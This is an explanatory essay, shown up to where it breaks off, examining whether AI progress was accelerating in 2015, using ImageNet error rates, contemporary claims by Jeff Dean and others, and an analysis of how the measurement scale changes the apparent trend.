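# Was AI progress accelerating in 2015? The evidence from error rates, company adoption and later measurement

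## What was claimed about AI progress in 2015?

In December 2015 several journalists and researchers wrote that artificial intelligence (AI) was advancing faster than before. The best-known example is an article by Jack Clark, then a Bloomberg reporter, which quoted the Google engineer Jeff Dean as saying that the pace was "actually speeding up". Most of the confidence came from deep learning, a family of methods that only a minority of researchers had pursued a few years earlier.

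### Neural networks and the change of 2012

In machine learning, a programmer supplies a general-purpose program with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes those numbers until the outputs fit a large collection of examples. Nobody writes out the rules for the task. A neural network is a program of this kind, and it has less to do with brains than the name suggests. In the interview *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data* (Gomes, 2014), Michael I. Jordan, a Berkeley professor and a leading authority on machine learning, called the artificial neuron "really a cartoon". The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. Statisticians had used the same arithmetic since the 1950s under the name logistic regression.

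A network stacks many such units in layers. Researchers usually train it by back-propagation, which compares the network's output with the correct answer and sends a correction signal backwards through the layers, changing all the weights a little. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers, trained on large amounts of data. In their 2015 Nature review, *Deep Learning*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton described such networks as learning representations of data "with multiple levels of abstraction". In a photograph, the early layers might detect edges, and later layers might detect parts of objects and then whole objects.

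Neural networks were an old idea and had been unpopular for long stretches. They were in disrepute when Geoffrey Hinton began graduate work in Edinburgh in 1972, according to Communications of the ACM, because a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had given researchers the impression that such devices were nonsense. By 1995 Yann LeCun had worked on them for almost a decade, and many computer scientists still thought the approach was a bad idea. *Teaching Machines to Understand Us* (MIT Technology Review, 2015) calls that first period of success "a false dawn".

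A result in the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest (2010 to 2017) in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, changed the mood. The contest was a benchmark, a fixed task and data set on which researchers score different systems to compare them. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a deep network and almost halved the next-best error rate. The win "shocked the computer vision community", according to the University of Toronto's *A.M. Turing Award, the 'Nobel Prize of computing,' given to Hinton*.

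Even then people remembered earlier disappointments. Scientific American's *Springtime for AI* recalls Minsky's 1967 claim that researchers would meet the challenge of AI within a generation. Markoff (2012) wrote in the New York Times, in *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs*, that the field had a history of "outbursts of misplaced enthusiasm followed by equally striking declines".

### Clark's article

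Clark (2015) published *Why 2015 Was a Breakthrough Year in Artificial Intelligence* on 8 December, the week Dean and many other AI researchers met in Montreal for the Neural Information Processing Systems conference. He called 2015 a landmark year after "a half-decade of quiet breakthroughs" and wrote that computers were "smarter and learning faster than ever". Dean's remark comes directly after this. It and Clark's "learning faster than ever" are the only statements in the article about the rate of progress itself, and Clark reported no figure with Dean's remark. Dean was well placed to judge because he could see a great deal of unpublished work, but he was also a senior fellow at the company with perhaps the most to gain from the impression his remark gave.

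Clark then offered six charts and briefly discussed each kind of evidence. The Toronto team won the top image-recognition contest in 2012, and Google eventually recruited all its members. By 2015, systems built on the team's approach had error rates of about 5 percent in tests, which Clark considered roughly equal to a human's. Google used deep learning sporadically in 2012 and in thousands of projects in 2015. CrowdFlower, a company that supplies structured data, told him that businesses were requesting dramatically more data for AI research. He also described work on simplified worlds, such as video games, in which software explores and records the results.

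A list of company news accompanies this evidence. Google researchers had made the cover of Nature with a system that learned to play old Atari games, Facebook had a way for computers to describe images to blind people, and Microsoft had shown automatic translation in Skype. The Japanese firm Preferred Networks was building AI for Fanuc's industrial robots, and Indico Data Labs had worked with a Facebook researcher on software that painted faces. The list also includes IBM's choice of AI as a potential growth area, which isn't a technical result. There is no matching list for 2013 or 2014, so this one can't show by itself that progress was faster in 2015.

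Clark attributed the good year to far more powerful and affordable cloud computing, more plentiful data sets, and free or cheap software tools. Together these had taken neural networks from "prohibitively expensive to relatively cheap". This plausibly explains why more people were using them. It supports a rising rate of improvement only if computing and data were growing faster than before and each extra unit of them still improved results as much as the last.

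Of these items, only the photo-recognition figure comes from a shared test, and Dean had used the same kind of evidence before. In March 2015, according to eWeek's *Google Exec Outlines Advances in Deep Learning*, he listed ImageNet error rates falling from 25.7 percent in 2011 to Google's own 4.8 percent that month, and called them "indicative of the kind of progress we're making". He was claiming then that progress was fast, and by December he was making a stronger claim.

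### Agreement and warnings

Others repeated the claim within weeks, with rather little evidence. 21st Century Tech's *Top Human Minds Meet in Montreal to Discuss Artificial Minds* (2015), a blog post from 9 December, saw "no doubt" that AI was evolving faster each year, and pointed to the word prediction and voice search on the blogger's phone. *The state of AI in 2015* (2016), a review from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), described the pace as "ever accelerating" and attributed this to more money and people going into the work.

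Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, made the most considered version of this claim. In *The Top A.I. Breakthroughs of 2015*, Mallah (2015) wrote on 29 December: "Those in the field acknowledge progress is accelerating year by year". He thought the pace still manageable. He gave no measure of the acceleration and named nobody who had acknowledged it. He also wrote that the vast majority of work in AI now built on results that other teams had published earlier in the same year, whereas references in most other fields span decades. A count of citation dates could test this, but such a short gap between publication and citation is also compatible with a high and constant rate of progress, or with researchers merely posting their papers sooner.

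In the rest of his article, Mallah sorts the year's research into five groups: abstracting across environments, intuitive understanding of concepts, creative abstract thought, "dreaming up visions", and fine motor skills. His examples are more technical than Clark's. One team had trained a single network on several Atari games so that it learned new ones faster, and another team's system answered SAT geometry questions about as well as the average American 11th-grader. Mallah warns that his language is anthropomorphic and that all these systems were still quite narrow.

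Several prominent researchers had meanwhile been trying to lower expectations. Jordan told Gomes in October 2014 that deep learning was "largely a rebranding of neural networks" and that its main success, the convolutional network (a design suited to images), already existed in the previous wave. He granted that machines could now name the object in a picture, but said they were far from understanding how several objects in a cluttered scene relate to each other, or what would happen if somebody sat on one of them. He called talk of a revolution "overwrought". Jordan later complained about how the magazine had presented the interview. Gomes replied in a comment under a post by Bob (2014) on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog that Jordan had approved everything except the headline and the lead-in, so the remarks about deep learning seem safe to use.

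LeCun, who by then headed Facebook's AI laboratory and was not sceptical of neural networks, was wary for a different reason. In *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun* (Piatetsky, 2014), he compared research to driving in thick fog, where a new technique feels like an open highway but may turn out to be a parking lot with a brick wall at the far end. He listed earlier waves that had ended in backlash, including neural nets, and said that deep learning might go the same way.

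At a workshop in July 2015, LeCun returned to the subject alongside Yoshua Bengio, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and three others. One of the organizers wrote up the discussion from memory, mostly in paraphrase, in *Brief Summary of the Panel Discussion at DL Workshop @ICML 2015* (2015). By this account, LeCun called overhyping dangerous. He blamed academics, startup founders, funding managers and journalists, with journalists lately the most to blame. Hassabis agreed about the danger but did not expect a third "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding like those that had followed earlier booms. Bengio said deep learning had not yet revolutionized language processing, despite huge progress in the past year.

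These warnings don't directly contradict Dean, because a field can be oversold and still be accelerating. Jordan disputed how much the systems could do and how new they were, and LeCun disputed how long the progress would last. Neither of them measured the rate of progress, and neither did Dean or Mallah.

### What "accelerating" would have to mean

People used "accelerating" to mean at least three things: that AI was improving quickly, that its rate of improvement was rising, and that more businesses were using it. Each can be true without the others, and each needs its own evidence.

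Fast improvement is the easiest claim to establish. It requires two dated scores on the same benchmark and something to compare the change with, such as the change over an earlier period. The fall in photo-recognition errors is reasonable evidence of fast improvement, at least for photographs.

Measuring whether AI use is spreading requires surveying the same population of firms at different dates. Google's project count covers only one company, and CrowdFlower's orders cover only one supplier's customers. Fortune's *AI Goes Mainstream* (January 2016), prompted by the Detroit auto show, was also a claim about use. Use can grow because a tool has become cheaper, even if it is no better, and Clark's list of causes implies something close to this.

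Acceleration in the strict sense is a rise in the rate of improvement. Detecting one takes at least three scores, and in practice several years of scores on both sides of the supposed change. It also requires a choice of scale. For error rates, the sensible choice is a proportional scale. If *e*(*t*) is the error in year *t*, the year's progress is log *e*(*t*−1) − log *e*(*t*), so a fall from 40 percent to 20 counts as much as a fall from 10 to 5. Progress is steady when these yearly steps are equal, and it accelerates when they grow and stay larger. A jump is a single step well above the earlier trend, after which progress may continue at the old rate or a new one.

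Some invented numbers show how easily the three patterns pass for one another:

| Pattern | Error at start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Yearly cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 40% | 30% | 22.5% | 16.9% | 25%, 25%, 25% |
| Acceleration | 40% | 36% | 27% | 16.9% | 10%, 25%, 37.5% |
| Jump | 40% | 36% | 18.8% | 16.9% | 10%, 48%, 10% |

Comparing only the start and end shows the same improvement in every row. In the bottom row, progress appears to be accelerating if the data stop at the second year, but the next year's result shows that this conclusion is wrong. Raw percentage points can make steady progress look like a slowdown. In the steady row, the error falls by 10 points, then 7.5, then 5.6. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) originally reported that progress in image recognition appeared to be slowing, based on raw accuracy. A correction at the top replaces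 this with roughly linear improvement in negative log error from 2010 to 2016, and a discontinuity in 2012.

The term "exponential" causes a related confusion. A quantity that grows exponentially grows at a constant proportional rate, so it isn't accelerating on a logarithmic scale. Exponential growth is also hard to identify early on. LeCun pointed out to Piatetsky that a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that climbs steeply and then levels off, feels very much like an exponential at first.

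In Clark's article, Dean compared the moment to the point in evolution when animals first developed eyes, a comparison that fits a jump better than an acceleration. A writer for Fortune made a similar point in 2016, saying that the breakthroughs people were noticing in many products were "in essence, the same breakthrough", deep neural networks. If that is right, a year with many firsts could be the result of applying one jump from 2012 to many different problems, while the underlying rate of progress stayed the same.

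Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, published *Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage 2015) in the same month as Clark's article. He observed that people were making all sorts of claims about the pace and drivers of AI progress, and that these "are rarely specified in enough detail to enable systematic evaluation". He described most existing work on evaluation as static, because a benchmark measures a system at one time. Extrapolation requires a dynamic model, with time or research effort as a variable.

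Brundage also objected to speaking of "the state of the art" in the singular, because the same algorithm will score differently on a consumer computer than on the world's largest cluster, and more training data or hand-tuning by experts will also change the score. A falling error rate therefore reflects several kinds of progress. He cited Katja Grace's 2013 analysis of several domains, in which better algorithms had improved performance about 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware had. Other things being equal, he found results less impressive when they relied on more human help, and he was impressed that DeepMind's Atari system needed no separate adjustment for each game.

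Whether progress is accelerating also depends on how much effort goes into it. If the number of researchers doubles and yearly progress goes up by half, progress has accelerated per year but slowed down per researcher. The HIIG review took the growth in money and people as a sign of acceleration, but on Brundage's approach those are inputs to be compared with measured results. He suggested measuring effort by funding or by research years adjusted for quality. He also cited evidence that a simple exponential trend often describes progress surprisingly well across a wide range of technologies. That makes steady proportional improvement a fair default and puts the burden of proof on whoever says that the rate has changed.

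Few people took up the programme. Nearly five years later, the research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) described modelling AI progress as still "an ambitious goal that has seen few efforts", and discontinuous progress, or jumps, as particularly difficult to handle.

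## How far did image-recognition errors fall between 2010 and 2017?

The ImageNet results are the evidence in Clark's article best suited to measuring a rate of progress. Over the eight contests from 2010 to 2017, the lowest error rate fell from 28.2 percent to 2.3 percent, a factor of about 12. That is fast by almost any standard, but judging whether the fall was accelerating is harder and requires some knowledge of how the contest worked.

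### The task and the scoring

The contest drew its pictures from ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million photographs sorted by the noun that describes them. The organisers, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, describe the procedure in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). They chose 1,000 categories, such as "red fox" and "water bottle". Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, voted on whether each candidate picture from Flickr and search engines showed the category.

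Each team received about 1.2 million labelled images for training and another 50,000 for checking and tuning its system. It also received the test images (150,000 in 2010 and 100,000 afterwards) without their labels. The team ran its system on the test images and sent the answers to an evaluation server, and the organisers published the scores when the competition closed. Because the test labels stayed secret, a system couldn't do well by memorising the answers.

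Each picture had only one official label, even if it showed several things, because labelling everything in more than a million pictures would have cost too much. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a picture that contains both a strawberry and an apple but has the label "strawberry". With a single guess, a system could correctly name the apple and still be marked wrong. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per image and counted the answer as correct if any of them matched the label.

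The resulting measure is the top-5 error. Let *N* be the number of test images, and let *d*ᵢⱼ be 0 if guess *j* for image *i* matches the official label and 1 if it doesn't. Then

error = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ minⱼ *d*ᵢⱼ

Suppose a system guesses Granny Smith, pomegranate, strawberry, fig and orange for the strawberry picture. The five values of *d* are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the smallest is 0, so the image adds nothing to the error. If the system had guessed lemon instead of strawberry, all five values would be 1 and the image would count as a full mistake, even though it does contain an apple. On this measure, the 2012 winner got about 16,400 of the 100,000 test images wrong, and the best 2017 system got 2,251 wrong. Random guessing gives an error of 99.5 percent, and one 2014 entry scored almost exactly that.

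At first the organisers also computed top-1 error, which counts only the system's most confident guess, and hierarchical error, which penalises confusing two breeds of dog less than confusing a dog with a container ship. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used only top-5 error.

In 2011 the organisers changed 321 of the test's 1,000 categories, and in 2012 they replaced another 90 with dog breeds, bringing the number of breeds to 120. The categories and test images then stayed the same, so scores from 2012 onwards are directly comparable. Comparisons with 2010 and 2011 are slightly less exact.

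### From hand-designed features to residual networks

The table lists the lowest classification error in each year among entries that used only the training data provided.

| Year | Team | Top-5 error | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC, Illinois and Rutgers | 28.2% | Hand-designed features |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | Hand-designed features |
| 2012 | University of Toronto | 16.4% | Deep convolutional network (AlexNet) |
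| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | Several convolutional networks averaged |
| 2014 | Google | 6.7% | Deeper and wider network (GoogLeNet) |
| 2015 | Microsoft | 3.57% | Residual networks |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | Ensemble of networks |
| 2017 | WMW | 2.25% | Ensemble of networks |

Some accounts give an error rate of 15.3 percent for 2012. That figure comes from another of the Toronto team's entries, one also trained on extra pictures from a larger ImageNet release.

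The winners of 2010 and 2011 used hand-designed features rather than neural networks. These features were fixed recipes for describing small patches of a picture, for example by the directions in which brightness changes. A coding step combined the patch descriptions into one long list of numbers for the whole picture, and a fairly simple classifier learned to separate the categories from these lists. Most of the ingenuity went into the features, and the computer learned mainly the final classification step.

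The Toronto network of 2012, now known as AlexNet after Alex Krizhevsky, learned its own features from the raw colour values of the pixels. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, so a pattern learned in one corner can be recognised in another. It had 60 million adjustable numbers, called parameters, spread across eight layers. Because the network was so large, the team trained it on graphics processors, chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. They also used dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them.

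The other teams' results in 2012 show that most of the improvement came from the change of method. The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, used hand-designed features and had an error rate of 26.2 percent. Xerox entered again and scored 27.1 percent, slightly worse than its winning score a year earlier. The new dog breeds may have made the test a bit harder, but the older approach made no visible progress that year, and AlexNet beat it by almost ten points. Sampling error can't explain a gap that large, since Russakovsky and colleagues put the 99.9 percent confidence interval for AlexNet's score at 16.0 to 16.8 percent.

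By the 2013 contest, the vast majority of entries used deep convolutional networks. The winner, Clarifai, averaged the outputs of several large networks, and its designers had chosen their structure with a technique for visualizing what a network's units respond to. Averaging helps because different networks make partly different mistakes. These scores therefore usually describe a combination of networks, and some of the progress came from building better combinations. In the 2014 contest, for example, an Oxford team's best single network had an error rate of 8.4 percent and its best combination 7.3 percent, according to the official ImageNet results.

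GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, processed its input at several scales within the same stage, using small and large filters side by side. This would normally take a lot of computation, so Google's team added layers that compress the data before the most demanding steps. The network could then be both deeper and wider without needing much more computation. The Oxford team took a simpler approach, testing what happened as it added layers, up to 19. It came second in classification and won the localization task, in which a system must also draw a box around the object. Both results suggested that deeper networks were more accurate.

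Beyond a certain depth, however, adding layers to an ordinary network made it worse, even on the pictures it had trained on. The extra layers could in principle have passed their input along unchanged and done no harm, but training didn't find this solution. Microsoft's residual networks of 2015 make it easy to find. A shortcut carries the input *x* of a small group of layers around the group and adds it to the group's output, so the result is *x* + *F*(*x*), where *F* is whatever the layers compute. The layers only have to learn a correction to *x*, and if no correction is useful, training can push *F* towards zero. The addition also gives the error signal a direct path back to the early layers during training. With this change, Microsoft trained a 152-layer network that needed less computation than Oxford's 19-layer one, and experimented with more than 1,000 layers on a set of smaller pictures.

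### The sequence inside 2015

Researchers could test new systems on the same images year-round, without waiting for the contest. Three companies published scores in the first months of 2015, so a single figure for that year leaves out several results.

Baidu, the Chinese search company, was the first of the three to report a result. Dean credited it with about 6 percent in his March talk, and the February version of its paper, *Deep Image* (2015), reports 5.33 percent. Baidu had built its own supercomputer for the purpose, which let it train bigger networks on higher-resolution pictures. Its number is the least trustworthy of the three, because the company was later found to have broken the rules for using the test server. Microsoft then reported 4.94 percent for a combination of networks and 5.71 percent for its best single one. It had let the network learn part of the shape of its units'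 nonlinear function, and had found a better way to set the starting weights, which made it possible to train 30-layer networks from scratch. Google followed in March with 4.8 percent.

eWeek's report of Dean's talk contains an error that affects how the numbers look. It attributes the 2011 figure at the start of his list to the best neural network in that year's contest, but Xerox's system wasn't a neural network. The fall Dean described therefore includes the change from one method to another, as well as progress within deep learning.

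Teams had to submit their entries for the 2015 contest by 13 November, and the organisers announced the results on 10 December, two days after Clark's article appeared. His "about 5 percent" was a fair summary of the published results when he wrote it, but the contest results made it out of date. Microsoft's error rate of 3.57 percent, the strongest image-recognition result of 2015, was about a quarter below Google's figure from March and a little over half of the previous contest's winning error rate. It was not yet public when Clark published Dean's remark that progress was speeding up.

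In the official ImageNet results for 2015, a team called ReCeption had an error rate of 3.581 percent, against Microsoft's 3.567. On 100,000 test images that is a difference of 14 pictures, far too few to say that one system was better at naming objects. The next team was at 4.58 percent. Residual networks became the standard design soon afterwards, but the contest alone doesn't show that they were much better than the alternatives at this task.

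By 2015 naming objects was no longer a separate event. ImageNet (2015) required every team to submit boxes as well as labels, although a team interested only in labels could return the whole picture as its box. The classification errors for 2015 to 2017 therefore come from entries to the localization task. In the ImageNet results for 2016, Trimps-Soushen had the lowest localization error and the lowest classification error, 2.991 percent. Two other teams were within about 0.05 percentage points of that classification error. In the 2017 results, WMW had the lowest classification error, 2.251 percent, but submitted no boxes. The localization winner, a team from Singapore and the Chinese company Qihoo, had a classification error of 3.4 percent.

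The contests were not exactly a year apart. The 2016 results were scheduled for 23 September, nine and a half months after the 2015 announcement (ImageNet, 2016). Researchers kept using the data set as a benchmark after the last contest, and they were still reporting gradual improvements two years later, according to the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019).

### More teams and harder tasks

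AlexNet's win also drew more teams into the contest. Russakovsky and colleagues count 11 teams in 2010, four in 2011 and six in 2012, then 24 in 2013 and 36 in 2014. The 2014 teams submitted 123 entries, and many cited the AlexNet paper as the basis for their systems. A newcomer could do well this way. Andrew Howard, who entered alone, had an error rate of 8.1 percent that year, the same as Microsoft's team. More entrants also meant more attempts at the lowest score, so part of the fall in error rates after 2012 presumably reflects extra effort.

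Errors also fell in two harder tasks in the contest. In localization, a system must label an object and draw a box around it, and the answer is correct only if the label is right and the box overlaps the true one by more than half. Object detection, which began in 2013, requires a system to find every instance of 200 categories in a picture, including small and partly hidden ones. It is scored by mean average precision, which is 100 percent for a perfect system and lower for one that misses objects, raises false alarms or reports the same object twice.

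| Year | Lowest localization error | Best detection score |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 42.5% | – |
| 2012 | 34.2% | – |
| 2013 | 29.9% | 22.6% |
| 2014 | 25.3% | 43.9% |
| 2015 | 9.0% | 62.1% |
| 2016 | 7.7% | 66.3% |
| 2017 | 6.2% | 73.2% |

The detection scores are less comparable from year to year than the classification errors. Between 2013 and 2014 the organisers added about 60,000 fully labelled training pictures, and Google's 43.9 percent also relied on training data from the classification task. The best entry without that data scored 37.2 percent. Russakovsky and colleagues looked at systems that teams had trained on both the old and the new data, and concluded that the larger detection set and the classification data each accounted for roughly 1 to 4 points of the 21-point gain. Better methods must account for most of the rest. For example, an Amsterdam team's 2013 system rose from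 22.6 to 26.3 percent when trained on the new data, and the team's improved 2014 system reached 32.0 percent on the same data.

For 2015 the organisers counted classification data as provided data, so 43.9 percent is the fairer starting point for measuring that year's gain. They also replaced some of the detection test pictures. Microsoft's system still improved the detection score by 18 points and came first in 194 of the 200 categories. Its localization error of 9.0 percent was little more than a third of the previous year's best, a much larger proportional fall than in classification.

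## Was the fall in errors speeding up?

Whether the winning error rates up to 2015 show acceleration depends on the scale used. The error rate fell by fewer percentage points in the 2015 contest than in the one before. But the share of remaining errors eliminated was slightly larger, and the increase in pictures per mistake was twice as large. Anyone who says that image recognition was accelerating therefore has to say on which scale, and preferably why they chose it.

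### The same results on three scales

The table compares the lowest error in each contest with the lowest in the previous contest. The proportional cut is the fall in percentage points divided by the previous error. The last two columns use 1 divided by the error, which is the average number of pictures per mistake. An error of 28.2 percent means one mistake in about every 3.5 pictures.

| Contest | Lowest error | Gain in points | Proportional cut | Pictures per mistake | Gain in pictures per mistake |
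|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | – | 3.5 | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| 2012 | 16.42% | 9.4 | 36% | 6.1 | 2.2 |
| 2013 | 11.74% | 4.7 | 29% | 8.5 | 2.4 |
| 2014 | 6.66% | 5.1 | 43% | 15.0 | 6.5 |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 3.1 | 46% | 28.0 | 13.0 |
| 2016 | 2.99% | 0.6 | 16% | 33.4 | 5.4 |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 0.7 | 25% | 44.4 | 11.0 |

Rounding the 2014 error rate from 6.66 to 6.7 percent changes the results slightly, making that year's improvement 5.0 percentage points and the 2015 reduction 47 percent.

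Measured in percentage points, the error rate fell far more in 2012, AlexNet's year, than in any other year, and 2015 had one of the smaller falls. The proportional cut grew from 29 percent in 2013 to 43 percent in 2014 and 46 percent in 2015, which looks like acceleration, although most of the increase came in 2014. Measuring the fall in log error ranks the years the same way, because a proportional cut of *c* is a step of −log(1 − *c*). The gain in pictures per mistake more than doubled in 2014 and doubled again in 2015. An observer in December 2015 could therefore have graphed the same results to show progress either speeding up or slowing down.

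The larger proportional cuts of 2014 and 2015 didn't last, which makes acceleration harder to defend. The cut was 16 percent in 2016 and 25 percent in 2017, smaller than in any contest from 2012 to 2015. Park, Liu and colleagues (2017), who presented the final results in *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017*, give 16.7 and 23.3 percent, apparently because they worked from errors rounded to a tenth of a point. Wrong labels in the test may explain some of the drop, since better methods can't remove the errors those labels cause.

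The way teams combined their networks doesn't explain the drop, because single networks improved almost as much. *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017), the paper behind the 2017 winner, compares single networks run once on each picture in ImageNet's validation set. Microsoft's 152-layer network from 2015 had an error rate of 6.7 percent, and the best new network had 4.47 percent. That is a cut of 33 percent over two contests, compared with 37 percent for the winning combinations.

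### Why the scales disagree

An error rate can't go below zero, so gains measured in percentage points must eventually shrink as systems keep improving. Once the winning error had reached 6.66 percent, no later system could match AlexNet's gain of 9.4 points, even by getting every picture right.

The disagreement is more general than this, because a change of scale can reverse the apparent trend while leaving the ranking of systems untouched. Let *e*(*t*) be the error at time *t*, and let *f* be any function that rises as the error falls, so that a better system always gets a higher score. Progress on the scale *f* is speeding up when the second derivative of *f*(*e*(*t*)) is positive:

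d²/d*t*² *f*(*e*(*t*)) = *f*′(*e*) · *e*″(*t*) + *f*″(*e*) · (*e*′(*t*))²

The first term is the bend in the error curve, converted into the units of the new scale. The second term comes from the bend in the scale and contains the square of the speed at which errors are falling, so its sign depends only on *f*″. Logarithms and reciprocals stretch the low-error end, which makes *f*″ positive. On those scales the second term adds some acceleration whenever errors are changing, even if they fall by the same number of points each year.

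For the three scales in the table, *f* is −*e*, −log *e* and 1/*e*. Working out the derivative for each shows that everything depends on a single number, *r* = *e* · *e*″ / (*e*′)². Progress accelerates

- in points if *r* is below 0,
- in log error if *r* is below 1,
- in the reciprocal if *r* is below 2.

An error that shrinks by a constant proportion has *r* equal to 1, so improvement slows in points, holds steady in log error and accelerates in the reciprocal. Points are the strictest test, because a series that accelerates in points also accelerates on the other two scales, but the reverse isn't always true.

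There are many more than three possible scales. Any error curve that falls continuously becomes a straight line under an *f* that assigns each error level the date when the curve reached it. So whether the data show acceleration depends on the scale, and the reason for choosing a scale has to come from outside the data.

### Which scale suits which question

Percentage points are a suitable measure for someone who pays the same amount for every mistake. If a photo library employs people to correct wrong labels, AlexNet's improvement on the previous winner saves about nine corrections per hundred pictures and Microsoft's in 2015 saves about three, so for the library, progress was slowing down.

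The reciprocal of the error rate is a suitable measure for a system that runs unattended until a mistake stops it, because its owner cares about the average length of a run. That average grew by 13 pictures in 2015, more than it had grown over all the earlier contests together. If the mistakes are spread fairly evenly, this owner could reasonably say that progress was speeding up a great deal.

Jeff Dean was talking about the pace of research, which isn't quite what either of them is asking about. *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, part of a search by the research group AI Impacts for sudden jumps in the history of technology, gives a reason why percentage points are a poor measure of that pace. Going from 50 percent wrong to 49 percent ought to be easier than halving an error of 2 percent, yet each is a gain of one point. This argument doesn't rule out using the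 logarithm or the reciprocal of the error rate, and AI Impacts considers both plausible.

The logarithm seems the better default because it treats every halving of the error rate alike, and because steady proportional improvement is common in other technologies. But going from 6 percent to 3 may take more ingenuity than going from 28 to 14. Anyone who thinks the later halvings are much harder has a reason to prefer the reciprocal, which makes the case for acceleration much stronger.

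### Constantin's correction

The blogger Sarah Constantin publicly changed her mind over this choice. In *Performance Trends in AI*, written in January 2017, she plotted the accuracy of ImageNet systems and saw it improve dramatically in 2012 and then level off. She thought accuracy might be following an S-shaped curve, and that image recognition might be nearly solved.

After her correction, progress in log error was roughly linear instead of slowing, apart from the jump in 2012. In a follow-up post she plotted six image-recognition benchmarks on the same scale. All showed an upward trend except possibly MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Some of the trends were clearly linear.

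Before the scale changed, she had described the returns to more computing as flattening out near human accuracy. Afterwards she expected more computing and data to bring steady gains, at least for a while, but she did not expect the curve to bend upwards.

Constantin was right to drop raw accuracy as a measure of slowdown, but "roughly linear" is a weak finding. A straight line accounts for 97 percent of the variation in the seven log errors from 2010 to 2016, 95 percent in the raw errors and 88 percent in the reciprocals. Seven numbers that fall every year will lie fairly close to a line on almost any sensible scale, and the fit can't distinguish a steady rate of decline from a moderately rising one. The log plot does show that errors fell by an average of about a third per year.

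### The jump in 2012

AI Impacts calculated how many years AlexNet was ahead of the earlier rate of progress. It found 3 years using the raw error, 4 using the log of the error and 6 using the reciprocal. These figures can be reproduced from the table. The lowest error fell by 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011 and by 9.4 points in 2012. At the earlier rate, a 9.4-point fall would have taken 3.9 years, which is 2.9 more than the one year it took. The same calculation gives 4.1 years for the log error and 5.7 for the reciprocal. All of these are well below ten years, the size of discontinuity that AI Impacts was testing for.

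All three figures depend on one earlier step, from 2010 to 2011. AI Impacts admits that this leaves the shape of the curve before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous", and the size of that step was partly luck. Xerox, the runner-up in 2010, had an error rate of 33.6 percent. If the winning team had not entered that year, the fall to 2011 would have been 7.8 percentage points instead of 2.4, and the same AlexNet result would have been only 0.2, 0.7 or 1.5 years ahead of trend.

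AlexNet's lead over that year's runner-up is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a trend. The lead was almost ten points, which is clearly a jump, at least on this task.

Other image collections show less of a jump. Florian Teschner, in *The Instant Rise of Machine Intelligence?*, looked at published errors on five of them, including MNIST. He plotted the trimmed average and the lowest error for each year, and no year stood out in either plot. He concluded that progress "looks like a continuous process" and that the excitement came from systems passing human-level performance. His plots use raw errors, and averaging over many papers smooths out sudden changes, although the plot of lowest errors avoids that problem. On MNIST, convolutional networks were already among the best methods in 1998, so there was no comparable change of method in 2012. The jump may well have been specific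 to sorting large numbers of ordinary photographs.

Every proportional cut in ImageNet error after 2012 was larger than the 9 percent cut of 2011, so errors probably fell faster with deep learning than before it, although the earlier rate is again based on only one step. That would be an acceleration around 2012. The cuts after 2015 were smaller than those of 2013 and 2014, so there was no second acceleration on ImageNet around 2015.

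### How much six contests can show

Sampling error is small compared with the gains up to 2015. The uncertainty about the trend comes from which teams happened to enter and when the organisers held the contest.

The table shows the proportional cuts in errors when one contest is left out and the improvement is spread evenly over the gap.

| Contest left out | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
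| None | 9% | 36% | 29% | 43% | 46% |
| 2011 | 24% | 24% | 29% | 43% | 46% |
| 2012 | 9% | 33% | 33% | 43% | 46% |
| 2013 | 9% | 36% | 36% | 36% | 46% |
| 2014 | 9% | 36% | 29% | 45% | 45% |

If the 2011 result is left out, the jump disappears and progress seems to accelerate smoothly. Leaving out 2013 instead makes the pace seem steady for three years before it picks up in 2015. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, leaves out both years. It calls the winning error "a fair proxy for the field's progress" and lists it for 2010, 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2017. From those entries a reader would calculate that the error fell by about 24 percent a year from 2010 to 2012, 36 percent a year from 2012 to 2014 and 47 percent in 2015, and would conclude that progress had been accelerating steadily until 2015.

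Changing the 2015 figure alone has an even larger effect. Without that year's two leading teams, the lowest error in 2015 would have been 4.58 percent. The yearly cuts in error from 2012 to 2016 would then have been 36, 29, 43, 31 and 35 percent, showing neither acceleration nor a later slowdown. The weak result in 2016 owed less to chance, because three teams finished almost level in that year's ImageNet results. The unusually low error of 2015 needs explaining, since it made progress look fast that year and slow the next.

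The time between results also varied. ImageNet (2011) and ImageNet (2012) released their full results in October, ImageNet (2013) in November, and ImageNet (2014) in August, only nine months later. The ImageNet results for 2015 came almost 16 months after that, while those in ImageNet (2016) and ImageNet (2017) each came less than ten months after the previous year's. Microsoft's team therefore had much longer to improve on the previous winner than Google's had in 2014. The next table converts each gain to a yearly rate. The yearly proportional cut is 1 − *r*^(365/*d*), where *r* is the ratio of the new error to the old one and *d* is the number of days between results.

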